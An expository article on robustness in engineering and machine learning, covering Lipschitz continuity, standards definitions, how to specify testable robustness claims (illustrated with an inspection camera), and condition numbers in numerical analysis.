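# Robustness as a System Property: How Small Changes in Inputs Affect Outputs and Performance

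## What robustness means and why a laboratory test can miss its absence

In engineering and computer science, robustness is the ability of a system to keep working as intended when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its designers assumed. A narrower definition, which is easier to quantify, is that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the outputs and in performance. A bathroom scale is robust in this sense if its reading changes from 70.0 kg to 70.1 kg when someone shifts their feet, but not if it jumps to 83 kg.

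Robustness means somewhat different things in different fields. Control engineers design a controller from a mathematical model of the machine it will run, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, but the real machine never quite matches the model. A robust controller, as IEEE's *Robustness* describes it, stays stable and meets its targets despite the mismatch. Software engineers use the word for programs that survive malformed files and overloaded computers. Machine-learning researchers use it for models that still work on a noisy photograph or a reworded sentence, but their usage is inconsistent. After summarising 380 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) concluded in *A.I. Robustness* that the notion is "ill-defined". The general definition they report, a model's insensitivity to miscalculated parameters, does not mention inputs.

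### Inputs, perturbations and distance

Here, a system is a function f that takes an input x and produces an output f(x). The input may be one number from a pressure sensor, a photograph or a paragraph of text, and it can include anything else that affects the result, such as the room temperature or a configuration setting. The nominal input is the one the system would receive if nothing had disturbed or corrupted it. A perturbation is a change from the nominal input x to another input x′. *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) gives two everyday examples: an embedded controller that works from slightly unreliable sensor data, and a handheld device that works from slightly stale satellite data.

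Whether a perturbation is small depends on how one measures the distance between x and x′. The obvious measure for single numbers is |x′ − x|, but there is no obvious choice for photographs. Researchers commonly use the number of pixels that differ, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, or the largest change to any one pixel. Suppose one perturbation brightens each of 10,000 pixels by one level, and another brightens a single pixel by 100 levels. The first is 10,000 times larger by the count of changed pixels, but the second is 100 times larger by the largest single change. The Euclidean distance is 100 for both. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, that such metrics are "choices of the analyst and not intrinsic properties of the world".

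A poor choice of distance measure can make a robustness test pointless. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query that looks up a user by number. If an attacker types "3 OR 1 = 1" where the program expects "3", the text grows by only nine characters, but the query returns the entire table of users. Conversely, if a program counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a file, shuffling the file can change nearly every position in it without changing the count. The paper proposes measuring distances between properties of the data that matter for the task, such as the number of logical operators in the typed text, instead of between the raw values.

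Once a distance is defined, sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes. For numerical systems, the natural measure is the ratio |f(x′) − f(x)| / |x′ − x|. Engineers call this ratio the gain when it is the same for every pair of inputs.

### Continuity and the Lipschitz condition

Continuity is the weakest mathematical version of "small change in, small change out". A function f is continuous at x if, for every output tolerance ε > 0, there is an input tolerance δ > 0 such that |x′ − x| < δ guarantees |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C is not continuous at 20 °C. The heating is off at 20 °C but on at any lower reading, even one a millionth of a degree lower, so no δ is small enough to keep the output from switching.

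Programs contain many such thresholds. Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2012), in *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs*, single out conditional statements and while-loops as places where a small variation in the data can cause a large variation in the result. Nevertheless, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) showed in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* that many everyday programs are continuous.

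Continuity is still a weak promise, because it puts no limit on how small δ has to be. The function f(x) = 1,000,000,000x is continuous everywhere, yet an engineer who needs its output to within 0.1 must hold the input to within one ten-billionth. The stronger requirement that rules this out is the Lipschitz condition:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L|x′ − x| for every pair of inputs x and x′.

This condition means that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant. If it is 3, an input error of 0.01 cannot produce an output error above 0.03, wherever in the range the input lies. The billion-fold function also satisfies the condition, but its Lipschitz constant is a billion, which at least makes its sensitivity visible.

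*Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) defines a robust program by a condition of this kind, but lets the constant grow with the size of the input, though not depend on the input's values. A program that sums a list is robust under this definition, because adding up n numbers, each wrong by at most ε, gives a total that is wrong by at most nε. The exponential function eˣ is continuous but not robust, because raising x from 0 to 0.01 raises eˣ by about 0.01, while raising x from 20 to 20.01 raises it by about 4.9 million. *Lipschitz Robustness of Timed I/O Systems* (Henzinger, Otop and Samanta, 2015) applies the same proportional bound to systems that respond to a stream of timed inputs. For such systems, some of the definitions that *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (2014) surveys also limit how long the effect of a passing disturbance may last.

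A statement about robustness has to include the range of inputs. For example, no finite L works for eˣ over all real numbers, but an L of about 2.72 is enough between 0 and 1. Robustness can therefore be local, concerning inputs near one nominal input, or global, concerning the whole domain of use, which is the range of inputs and conditions in which the makers intend the system to work.

A strict Lipschitz condition can also reject programs that nobody would object to. Gazeau and colleagues take the function f(x) = x/16, whose Lipschitz constant is 1/16, and consider a computer that stores only multiples of 2⁻³² and rounds down. The inputs 1 and 1 − 2⁻³² are one storage step apart. Their exact outputs differ by a sixteenth of a step, but rounding pushes the second output down to the next multiple, so the stored outputs differ by a full step. The constant has gone from 1/16 to 1 although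 the formula is the same. Their second case is a program that searches for an answer in steps of size e and stops when it is close enough. The answer is always correct to within e, and yet it jumps as the input varies, so no finite L exists. They repair the condition by adding an allowance:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L|x′ − x| + ε,

and they require it only of inputs that lie within a chosen distance of each other. With ε equal to the storage step in the first case and to e in the second, both programs pass. This is probably the form an engineer should want, since every digital system rounds somewhere.

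Classifiers need another form of the definition, since labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no natural distance between them. Delseny and colleagues count a network as locally robust at x, with radius δ, if it gives every input within δ of x the same label as x. No useful classifier can have this property at every point of a continuous range of inputs, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. Robustness in practice therefore depends on how far the inputs that actually occur lie from a boundary.

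### Three definitions in use

Standards bodies have mostly defined robustness in words, and more broadly than mathematicians have. The IEEE's standard glossary of software engineering terms, 610.12 (IEEE, 1990), defined it as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The vocabulary that replaced the glossary (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017) kept this definition word for word. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has a very similar one.

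The IEEE definition covers invalid inputs, such as the date 31 February in a web form, and stressful conditions, such as ten times a server's normal traffic, but not small errors in valid inputs. A program could handle every malformed file gracefully and still magnify the error in a temperature reading of 20.01 °C, when the true value is 20.00 °C, into a serious one. The word "correctly" in the definition is also vague. *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness* (Shahrokni and Feldt, 2013) relates the definition to graceful degradation, in which a system under stress delivers part of its function, so someone has to decide which part is enough. The review also finds that most academic work addresses only limited parts of the definition, which may explain why people who cite it can mean different things.

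For AI systems the usual reference is ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on neural networks. It defines an AI system as robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and a note includes hardware failure among those circumstances. The definition therefore covers small errors, large changes, deliberate attacks and broken equipment. No system satisfies it if it is read literally, since no image classifier maintains its performance when the camera lens is covered. A later draft in the same series, ISO/IEC (2025), repeats the phrase but acknowledges that it covers "multiple related properties", for which assessors must specify the domain, the changes and the thresholds beforehand. The word "performance" is also ambiguous. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, software engineers typically use it to mean speed and efficiency, while AI researchers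 use it to mean how well a system does its task.

Under the narrow definition, a robust model is one whose output moves only slightly when its input does. Continuity and the Lipschitz condition make this definition exact. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a study of the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found the same intuition under all the research definitions they compared. They consider it too abstract to use as it stands. Someone still has to decide what counts as small, and which output or aspect of performance has to hold steady.

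Completing the definition can answer these objections. Even then, the narrow definition excludes invalid input, equipment failure, large changes and correctness. But it gives engineers a number they can calculate, measure and sometimes prove, which neither of the broader definitions does without further work. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, a reference for systems engineers, lists three definitions, including the IEEE wording. A supplier who advertises a "robust" product could mean any of these.

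### Stable answers and good answers

A screening program that labels every scan "no tumour" is perfectly stable, but it is wrong about every patient who has a tumour. Its flip rate, the share of perturbed inputs on which the decision differs from the decision on the nominal input, is zero. Even for an accurate system, zero sensitivity is not always the aim. A thermometer should have a gain of 1, and one with a gain of 0 is broken. The ISO/IEC draft accordingly separates stability, where the output should not change at all, from sensitivity, where the output may change but must stay within a given neighbourhood.

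Accuracy can stay the same while many individual decisions change, and this failure is easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. After a slight blur, 50 of the correct labels become wrong and 50 of the wrong ones become correct. Accuracy is still 90%, but at least 100 decisions have changed, a flip rate of at least 10%. If the perturbation does not change the correct answers, accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate, because only a changed decision can go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A low flip rate therefore guarantees that accuracy will stay nearly the same.

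How much this matters depends on who relies on the output. Gazeau and colleagues discuss Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. Small changes to the lengths of the links change the shortest distance only slightly, but they can greatly change the choices the algorithm makes along the way. Suppose two routes are 10.00 km and 10.01 km long. An error that adds 0.02 km to the first makes the algorithm pick the second, and the shortest distance it computes rises from 10.00 km to 10.01 km. The switch makes little difference to a driver, who travels only 10 metres farther, but it matters to a road crew that has already gone out to clear the first route.

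Accuracy on a test set is a poor substitute for measuring robustness. Delseny and colleagues call an average over a dataset "definitely not a sufficient criterion" for whether a system is safe or reliable. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, cite research in which models with the same test accuracy behaved very differently on individual cases. Test scores would give no grounds for choosing between two such models, even though one might be far more fragile.

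Repeatability is a separate property, meaning that the same input gives the same output each time. An ordinary deterministic program is perfectly repeatable, whatever its gain. For example, f(x) = 200x returns the same answer to x = 1 on every run. A kitchen scale whose reading jitters by a gram is less repeatable, but it may be far less sensitive to a slight error in its input.

Large shifts in conditions also need separate treatment. If L = 2 and the input moves by 10, the Lipschitz condition allows the output to move by as much as 20, which is too loose a bound to be of much use. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes in-domain robustness from out-of-domain robustness, using the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a cheap microphone are within the domain, while a speaker of Austrian German is outside it.

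In another of the draft's examples, the mix of speakers changes but no individual input is perturbed. The designers expect equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of the actual users are male. If the recogniser handles 85% of male and 95% of female speakers correctly, it scores 90% on the expected mix and 87% on the actual one. An analysis of small input changes would not reveal this three-point drop, because each speaker gets the same result as before.

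### How laboratory testing misses sensitivity

Laboratory staff try hard to keep inputs at their nominal values. Technicians calibrate the sensors against a reference, and researchers drop blurred pictures and garbled records from the dataset. Everyone reruns the same test cases so that results are comparable from week to week. These are good practices, but they leave the tests with few perturbations, most of them tiny. Ten thousand runs on one stored input measure repeatability very thoroughly but cover only one point in the input range. Delseny and colleagues call the study of normal conditions necessary but insufficient, and the 2021 ISO/IEC report cautions that the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance.

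Two hypothetical systems, A and B, give the same correct output at the nominal input. System A has a gain of 2 and system B a gain of 200. The specification allows an output error of at most 0.1. A well-calibrated sensor in the laboratory is off by 0.0001. After some months of heat and vibration in the field, the same type of sensor is off by 0.01.

| | Input offset | Output error of A (gain 2) | Output error of B (gain 200) |
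|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.0001 | 0.0002, pass | 0.02, pass |
| Field | 0.01 | 0.02, pass | 2.0, fail |

B passes the laboratory test with a fifth of the permitted error, but in the field its error exceeds the limit by a factor of 20, even though B itself has not changed.

Any system passes when its gain times the input offset is at most 0.1. Systems with gains up to 1,000 pass with the laboratory's offset, but only those with gains up to 10 pass with the field's. Systems with gains between 10 and 1,000 therefore pass in the laboratory and fail in use, and the laboratory result does not distinguish them from A. Better calibration makes this problem worse, because if the technicians cut their offset to 0.00001, systems with gains up to 10,000 will pass.

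The laboratory results did contain some evidence of the difference, since B's error was already 100 times A's. An engineer who recorded the errors themselves, along with the offset, could have calculated both gains. But the offset is whatever remains after calibration, and often nobody knows its value. Deliberately adding a known offset of 0.01 solves that problem and reveals B's high gain in one run. A field trial, which tests the system in the actual situations it is intended for, would also reveal it, but the error of 2.0 would then affect someone.

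Both systems are also easy cases, because their gains are constant, so a gain measured near the nominal input also applies farther from it. A third system might have a gain of 2 only while the input stays within 0.005 of nominal. Beyond that, a conditional statement switches it to another formula, whose output is too high by 1. An engineer who correctly measures the gain in the laboratory gets 2 and predicts a field error of 0.02. The actual error is about 1, and the engineer could not have found it with any measurement within 0.005 of the nominal input.

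## Stating what changes a system must tolerate

An engineer who knows that a sensor drifts by 0.01 in the field will test at 0.01, and will catch a formula that switches at 0.005. The engineer has to learn the size of the drift from the conditions in which the sensor is used, because examining the system will not reveal it. Calling a system "robust" does not state how large a change it tolerates, so auditors work with robustness claims, which are statements specific enough for a test to prove them wrong.

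Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that an assessment must specify what is being assessed, what behaviour it must maintain (with a criterion for what is acceptable), and under what condition. Their example is an image classifier that must maintain a stated minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity affects the images. They drew up their audit requirements from 74 published studies and had 128 practitioners rate them.

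The condition in this scheme combines the range of ordinary inputs with the changes to them. The behaviour likewise combines how far one output may move with how often it may move farther. It helps to decide these matters separately, which gives a claim five parts:

- the system or component;
- the domain of use, meaning the ordinary inputs to which the claim applies;
- the perturbation set, meaning the changes to each of those inputs that the system must tolerate;
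- the permitted output change;
- the pass threshold, meaning how often the output must stay within the permitted change.

If a robustness claim leaves out one part, a supplier can defend almost any result. Suppose a supplier tests a defect-detection model on stored images at several brightness levels, and it passes. The customer's camera has automatic exposure, which brightens dark images and makes them grainier, so in the factory the model receives images unlike any in the test. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from interactions between components. They accept claims about either a model alone or the whole system, but the claim has to specify which.

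The domain of use needs to be stated with similar care. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), part 2 of the series quoted earlier, describes a domain by listing attributes and their limits. For a face detector, it suggests faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible. A robustness claim for that domain would not cover a customer's complaint about a face 25 pixels wide.

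### Where the perturbations come from

The draft of part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) describes two ways to find the changes that belong in the perturbation set. In the top-down method, engineers break the domain into conditions that can vary, such as weather, lighting and road surface for a self-driving car. In the bottom-up method, they collect failures and odd inputs from the field and look for kinds of change that nobody had listed. The draft recommends the top-down method at the start of a project, when there is usually no field data, and expects developers to correct the list later.

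A top-down list includes only the changes that designers can think of, and field data include only those that have already happened and been logged. Delseny and colleagues add that the range of inputs for a task such as pedestrian detection is so large that nobody can define exactly what an abnormal input would be. A robustness claim for such a task can still be precise, but it will cover only the conditions that people have identified.

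Field data can also help determine how large a change the system must tolerate. For example, a camera might inspect metal brackets on a production line and accept or reject each one. The lamp's datasheet might list a 4% loss of light between replacements, while a light meter left beside the line for a month might record swings of up to 9% because forklifts park in front of the window. A robustness claim based on the datasheet would be too narrow for this factory, but the measurements would justify one that covers changes of up to 10%.

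Perturbations also occur together. The draft requires testers to assess each one separately where possible, and then to assess "meaningful combinations". Testers must decide which combinations are meaningful, but they can often use physics to do so. For instance, a camera with automatic exposure keeps its shutter open longer in dim light, so darkness and motion blur tend to occur together.

A claim should also state whether it covers deliberate attacks, as Owotogbe and colleagues require. A threshold such as 99% of cases makes sense in ordinary use, where perturbations occur by chance, but not against an attacker who can find the remaining 1% and use only those.

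### What makes a change small

Most perturbation sets contain every change up to some size, as measured by a chosen distance. That size should be large enough to include the variation that occurs in actual use, and small enough that the task's correct answer stays the same throughout the set. For some distances, no size meets both requirements.

The largest change per coordinate is a natural measure when each number in the input has its own error limit. A controller might read a thermometer accurate to 0.5 °C and a pressure gauge accurate to 2 kPa. It should tolerate every combination of errors within those limits, which the datasheets justify. The engineer first has to divide each error by its limit, since no single radius makes sense for both degrees and kilopascals. For an image, rounding each pixel to a whole grey level justifies a radius of half a level. Much larger radii are harder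 to defend. Random changes of up to 16 levels out of 255 have no meaning, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which other changes within that limit made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

Euclidean distance suits random errors spread over many coordinates, because their combined size is predictable. If each of 10,000 pixels carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of one grey level, the total change is close to √10,000 = 100 levels, and a radius of 102 covers nearly all such noise. It also covers a crack that darkens 25 pixels by 20 levels each, since √(25 × 20²) = 100. An engineer who claims that the bracket camera's decision stays the same for every change within that radius is therefore claiming that the crack would not affect it. Tramèr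 and colleagues show the same problem in a photograph of a goldfinch, where a barely visible random change has the same Euclidean size as one that replaces the bird with a pineapple. It is probably better to specify the noise itself, with its distribution, than to include every change of equal length.

Describing changes with physical parameters avoids much of this trouble. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define a perturbation as a function with a few parameters, each with a permitted range. Their brightness perturbation adds the same amount ε to every pixel, and their translation shifts the image by i rows and j columns. The brightness perturbations of an image therefore form a line segment, even though the image has thousands of pixels. An engineer can justify the range of ε with light meter readings, or a range of rotation with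 the tolerance of the camera mount.

A small physical change can greatly alter individual pixels. Rotating a sharp black-and-white image by one degree turns some pixels along the edges from black to white, the largest change a pixel can undergo, yet the object is plainly the same. The task still limits how much rotation a system should tolerate, because a handwritten 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

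Text has no natural unit for measuring the size of a change. Changing one letter turns "the payment is now due" into "the payment is not due", while a faithful paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. A perturbation set for text therefore has to consist of versions that should receive the same answer. The ISO/IEC draft suggests swapping random characters with their neighbours, or adding a random web address to the end of a social media post, and checking that the output does not change. Even these small edits need to be checked, because swapping two neighbouring letters turns "causal" into "casual".

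The best reason to require a system to tolerate a change to its input text is that people who have not seen the system's output agree that the right answer stays the same. Their judgement depends on the task. Making a blunt question polite does not change the right answer for a system that looks up train times, but it does for one that grades tone.

An ideal distance would always put inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had it could label a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. So a robustness claim should include the reason for choosing its distance.

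### Ignoring changes that matter

When the perturbation set is too large, a system can satisfy the robustness claim by ignoring changes that should alter its output. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models trained for robustness still classified the image as a 3.

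Their most striking result concerns a model with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, it would give the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers made 100 altered digits with an algorithm that aligned an image of a different digit with the original, then moved the original towards it within the 0.4 limit. They also altered 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. For 88% of the handmade images at the 0.4 limit, at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

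The certified model agreed with the people on only 12% of the handmade images and about 60% of the automated ones. The model did keep its label across the perturbation set, as the proof guaranteed, but the set contained images whose correct label had changed.

A limit of 0.4 was bound to be hard to defend because it is close to 0.5, at which no classifier could be stable around both a 3 and a 5. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so it would have to be given both labels.

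Training for robustness made the problem worse. Among the automated images at the 0.4 limit that changed the label people gave, an undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time, while one of the robust models matched it 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, and these agreed with people less and less on the altered digits. These measurements come from small, simple images, which the researchers chose because no other vision dataset then had models with such strong robustness. The numbers may well differ for photographs. But on any dataset, a system that must give the same answer for every input in a set will get some wrong if those inputs have different correct answers.

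The remedy is to pair a stability claim with a claim about changes that must alter the output. The ISO/IEC draft gives an example for programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that the program's confidence in "positive" rises, or at least does not fall by more than a set amount.

### One input or the whole domain

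One example of a local claim in ISO/IEC's part 2 is that a network that correctly labels a photograph as a car will give the same label to every rotation of that photograph within 5 degrees. Proving this shows nothing about how the network handles a different photograph. A global claim is closer to what a buyer wants, but it is harder to specify. Part 2 mentions air-traffic collision avoidance as a manageable case, since each input has a physical meaning and engineers can give its valid range. Nobody can give comparable ranges for the pixels of a valid photograph. Sources also differ in how they use "global", which Delseny and colleagues extend to changes in a system's design choices and internal settings.

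A classifier cannot satisfy the global claim that no permitted perturbation ever changes a label, because a small change can move an input across a boundary between labels. If an engineer blends a picture of an intact bracket into a picture of a cracked one in 1,000 steps, the camera's decision must change between two pictures that are almost identical.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes from this that the robustness of any useful classifier "cannot be certified". That seems right for claims about every conceivable input, but too strong in general. Researchers have found several ways to write claims that allow for the boundary.

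Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen restrict the global claim to inputs on which the network is confident. They measure confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and look for the smallest gap δ that guarantees an unchanged label. If δ is 3 for some perturbation, that perturbation cannot change the label of an image that scores 9 for "2" and 4 for the next most likely digit, because the gap is 5. They also allow weaker claims, for example that the network may label a perturbed image of a dog as a cat but never as a truck.

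Such a claim has two weaknesses. First, δ may be so high that few real inputs reach it, so anyone making the claim should report what share of production images do. Second, "every input" includes images of pure noise, because there is generally no formal description of meaningful images that would exclude them. This may make δ higher than real images require.

Another option is to let the classifier decline to answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build networks that output "no decision" in a margin between the classes. If the margin is wide enough, two inputs within a distance ε of each other cannot be assigned to different classes. For example, a gauge that measures scratches might accept depths below 0.28 mm, reject depths above 0.32 mm and refer everything in between to a person. An error of up to 0.04 mm can then turn an acceptance into a referral,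 but never into a rejection. A gauge that referred every part would also satisfy this claim, so the claim needs a limit on referrals.

The simplest compromise is to check the neighbourhoods of many representative inputs and require the system to be robust in a stated share of them. This doesn't guarantee robustness around any particular input, but an ordinary test laboratory can check the resulting claim about the whole domain by sampling.

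### Four properties and a threshold set in advance

ISO/IEC's part 2 names four properties that claims about a neural network can address. One of these, stability, is the natural choice for decisions such as accept or reject, which should not change at all. A stability question can be closed (does the variation stay under this threshold?) or open (what is the largest region in which the output remains stable?). Results for two networks are comparable only if both perform the same task and engineers checked the same property over the same domain.

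Sensitivity suits numerical outputs. If the bracket camera also measured widths, the claim might allow the measurement to vary by 0.02 mm. A note in the 2023 text describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its output when the input change is informative. The earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), more sensibly describes sensitivity as responding to informative change and stability as not responding to noise, so the published note is probably a misprint.

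Relevance is how much each part of the input influences the output compared with the other parts. Suppose the camera has learned to reject brackets that lie on a stain on the conveyor belt, because the cracked ones happened to lie there. Its decisions could be stable and accurate until someone cleans the belt. A relevance analysis might reveal the mistake beforehand by showing that the stain drives the decision. However, according to the part 3 draft, an analyst has to interpret each input separately and subjectively, and the findings may not generalise. That makes it hard to set a pass threshold for relevance.

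Reachability is whether a system can end up in a particular set of states, such as off the road. It applies to systems that act repeatedly, where each action affects the next input. Small errors can add up even if each would pass a stability or sensitivity test. A vehicle whose heading is wrong by a constant 0.1 degrees is about 1.7 metres off course after a kilometre.

Whatever the property, someone has to decide what result counts as a pass. The part 3 draft requires testers to set this threshold "ahead of the assessment" and to justify it in the documentation. If they set none at the start of the project, they must set one during development, using a baseline measurement of performance. Depending on the method, the threshold may be a maximum drop in accuracy, a maximum share of failed tests or a maximum probability of failure. Setting it before the assessment keeps testers from fitting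 the threshold to the result, for example by choosing 98% after measuring 98.6%.

The threshold should depend on the consequences of failure. On a line that makes 5,000 brackets a day, a threshold of 99% permits up to 50 changed decisions a day, and one of 99.9% permits up to 5. If nearly all of these are sound brackets that the camera wrongly rejects, one inspector could recheck 50. If they are cracked brackets that would reach customers, even 5 may be too many. Owotogbe and colleagues also want thresholds tailored to the domain, but they want standard measures so that results are comparable. A factory can do both by using a common measure, such as the flip rate, and setting its own threshold.

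Part 3 is still a draft, so its rule on thresholds is not yet part of a published international standard. The British standards body, BSI (2026), issued the draft on 2 February 2026. Voting on the ISO/IEC document closed on 28 April, according to the Serbian standards institute, and the ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development.

### A complete claim for an inspection camera

A short claim for the bracket camera might be that the accept or reject decision stays the same in at least 99% of cases when brightness varies by up to 10%. This is much better than "robust to lighting", but two engineers could still test it in good faith and get different results.

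They might disagree about what 10% means. If one adds a tenth of the full scale to every pixel, following the additive definition of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, a dark pixel at level 20 out of 255 rises to about 45. If the other multiplies every pixel by 1.1, it rises to 22. Multiplication is closer to what a changing lamp does, provided that the camera's readings are proportional to the light. It would also raise pixels at 240 and 250 to 264 and 275, but the scale stops at 255, so both end up at 255 and a faint scratch between them disappears. A real sensor saturates in much the same way, so the test should include this effect.

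They might also disagree about what the 99% refers to. Suppose they test 1,000 brackets at 20 brightness levels each, and the camera changes its decision on 200 of the brackets, only at the darkest level. If each bracket at each level counts as a case, 200 of 20,000 decisions change, or 1%, and the camera passes. If a case is a bracket on which the decision must stay the same at every level, only 800 of 1,000 succeed, or 80%, and the camera fails. The first reading measures probabilistic robustness, and the second measures worst-case robustness for each bracket over the tested levels. The first is reasonable for light that drifts at random.

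A more serious gap remains even when both engineers agree on the wording. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 brackets are cracked, and the camera rejects all 10 at nominal brightness but accepts them at each of the other 20 levels. That again makes 200 flips in 20,000 cases, so the camera passes with 99%, although it misses every cracked bracket whenever the brightness isn't nominal. The threshold therefore has to apply separately to brackets the camera accepts at nominal brightness and those it rejects. Ten rejected brackets are too few to support a 99% figure, so the testers would have to collect more of them.

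With these points settled, the claim reads as follows.

| Part | Claim for the bracket camera |
|---|---|
| System or component | The camera, its lens and version 2.1 of its software, with exposure fixed; the lamp is not included |
| Domain of use | Steel brackets of one type, clean and dry, in the normal position on the production line |
| Perturbation set | Brightness from 10% below to 10% above nominal, with the light on the whole image scaled by the same factor |
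| Permitted output change | None: the accept or reject decision is the same as for the same bracket at nominal brightness |
| Pass threshold | At least 99% of cases, separately for brackets accepted and brackets rejected at nominal brightness; a case is one bracket at one brightness level drawn evenly from the range |

A camera that accepts everything would fail the second half of the threshold, because there would be no rejected brackets to test. A camera that rejects brackets at random would still pass if it always gave the same bracket the same verdict. The claim therefore needs a second claim alongside it, about changes that matter, stating that when a bracket has a crack at least 0.5 mm long, the camera rejects it in at least 99% of cases over the same range of brightness. The 0.5 mm, like the 10%, needs a reason, which has to come from someone who knows how long a crack can be before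 the bracket breaks.

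## Calculating how much a function or program amplifies an input error

An engineer who has a system's formula or source code can often calculate how far its output will move before running any tests. For a smooth function of one number, the derivative is the local amplification factor:

f(x + Δx) − f(x) ≈ f′(x) · Δx

The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, so an input error of 0.01 should move the output by about 0.06. The exact change is 0.0601.

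A system with several inputs and outputs has one such factor for each pairing of an input with an output. The Jacobian is the matrix that collects them. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes when only input j changes. Suppose a surveyor stands a distance d = 50 m from a tower and measures an angle θ = 60° from eye level to the top. The height above eye level is d · tan θ, and the line of sight to the top has length d / cos θ. The Jacobian is:

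| | Per metre of error in distance | Per degree of error in angle |
|---|---|---|
| Height (86.6 m) | 1.73 m | 3.49 m |
| Line of sight (100 m) | 2.00 m | 3.02 m |

If the distance may be wrong by 0.1 m and the angle by 0.1°, the height may be wrong by about 0.17 + 0.35 = 0.52 m.

The norm of the Jacobian reduces the table to one number, the largest output change that an input change of size 1 can cause. For a differentiable function, *A Course on Numerical Linear Algebra* equates this norm with the absolute condition number. The norm depends on how one measures the size of a change. If each of the two inputs is measured in units of its error limit, and the size of a change is its largest entry, the norm here is 0.52 m.

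Each of these factors applies only near the input where it was calculated. If the surveyor measures 80° from the same distance, an error of 0.1° changes the height by 2.9 m instead of 0.35 m. For a smooth function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant over a range is the largest absolute value of the derivative on that range.

### Sensitive problems and unstable algorithms

An error of half a metre matters more for a garden wall than for a tower, so numerical analysts usually compare percentage changes. The relative condition number is the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in the input, for the worst very small change. For a smooth function of one number it is

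κ = |x · f′(x) / f(x)|.

The relative condition number, κ = |x f′(x) / f(x)|, is approximately the factor by which a function amplifies a small relative error in its input. For f(x) = x², κ is 2 for every nonzero x, so a 1% error in x becomes an error of about 2% in the output. For f(x) = x − 1 at x = 1.0001, the derivative is only 1, but κ is 10,001. Raising the input by 0.001% raises the output by about 10%, because the output is only 0.0001 before the change.

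A large error in a computed answer can come from the problem or from the method of solving it. To separate the two, analysts define the backward error as the change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. *Principles of backward error analysis* shows that the error in the answer is roughly the problem's sensitivity to input changes multiplied by the backward error. An algorithm with a tiny backward error can therefore still give a poor answer to a sensitive problem.

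An unstable algorithm gives a poor answer to a problem that is not sensitive. For example, √(x + 1) − √x has a condition number of about 0.5 at x = 1,000,000, but a calculator that keeps seven digits rounds both square roots to 1000.000 and returns 0 instead of about 0.0005. The equivalent formula 1 / (√(x + 1) + √x) gives 0.0005 on the same calculator. A programmer can fix this kind of error by rewriting the code, but a sensitive problem requires better input data or a different question.

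The following pair of equations is a sensitive problem:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution (1, 1), since subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001. If the last number changes to 2.0002, the subtraction leaves 0.0001y = 0.0002 and the solution moves to (0, 2). Changing one number by 0.005% therefore changes both unknowns by 1. This sensitivity comes from the equations rather than the algorithm, because (0, 2) is the exact solution of the new equations. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift of one line moves the crossing point a long way.

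For linear equations with a fixed coefficient matrix A, the condition number is ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖, the norm of the matrix times the norm of its inverse. If we measure a change by its largest absolute entry, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For example, if the rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001), its norm is 2.0001. The rows of A⁻¹ are then (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000), so its norm is 20,001. The condition number is therefore about 40,000.

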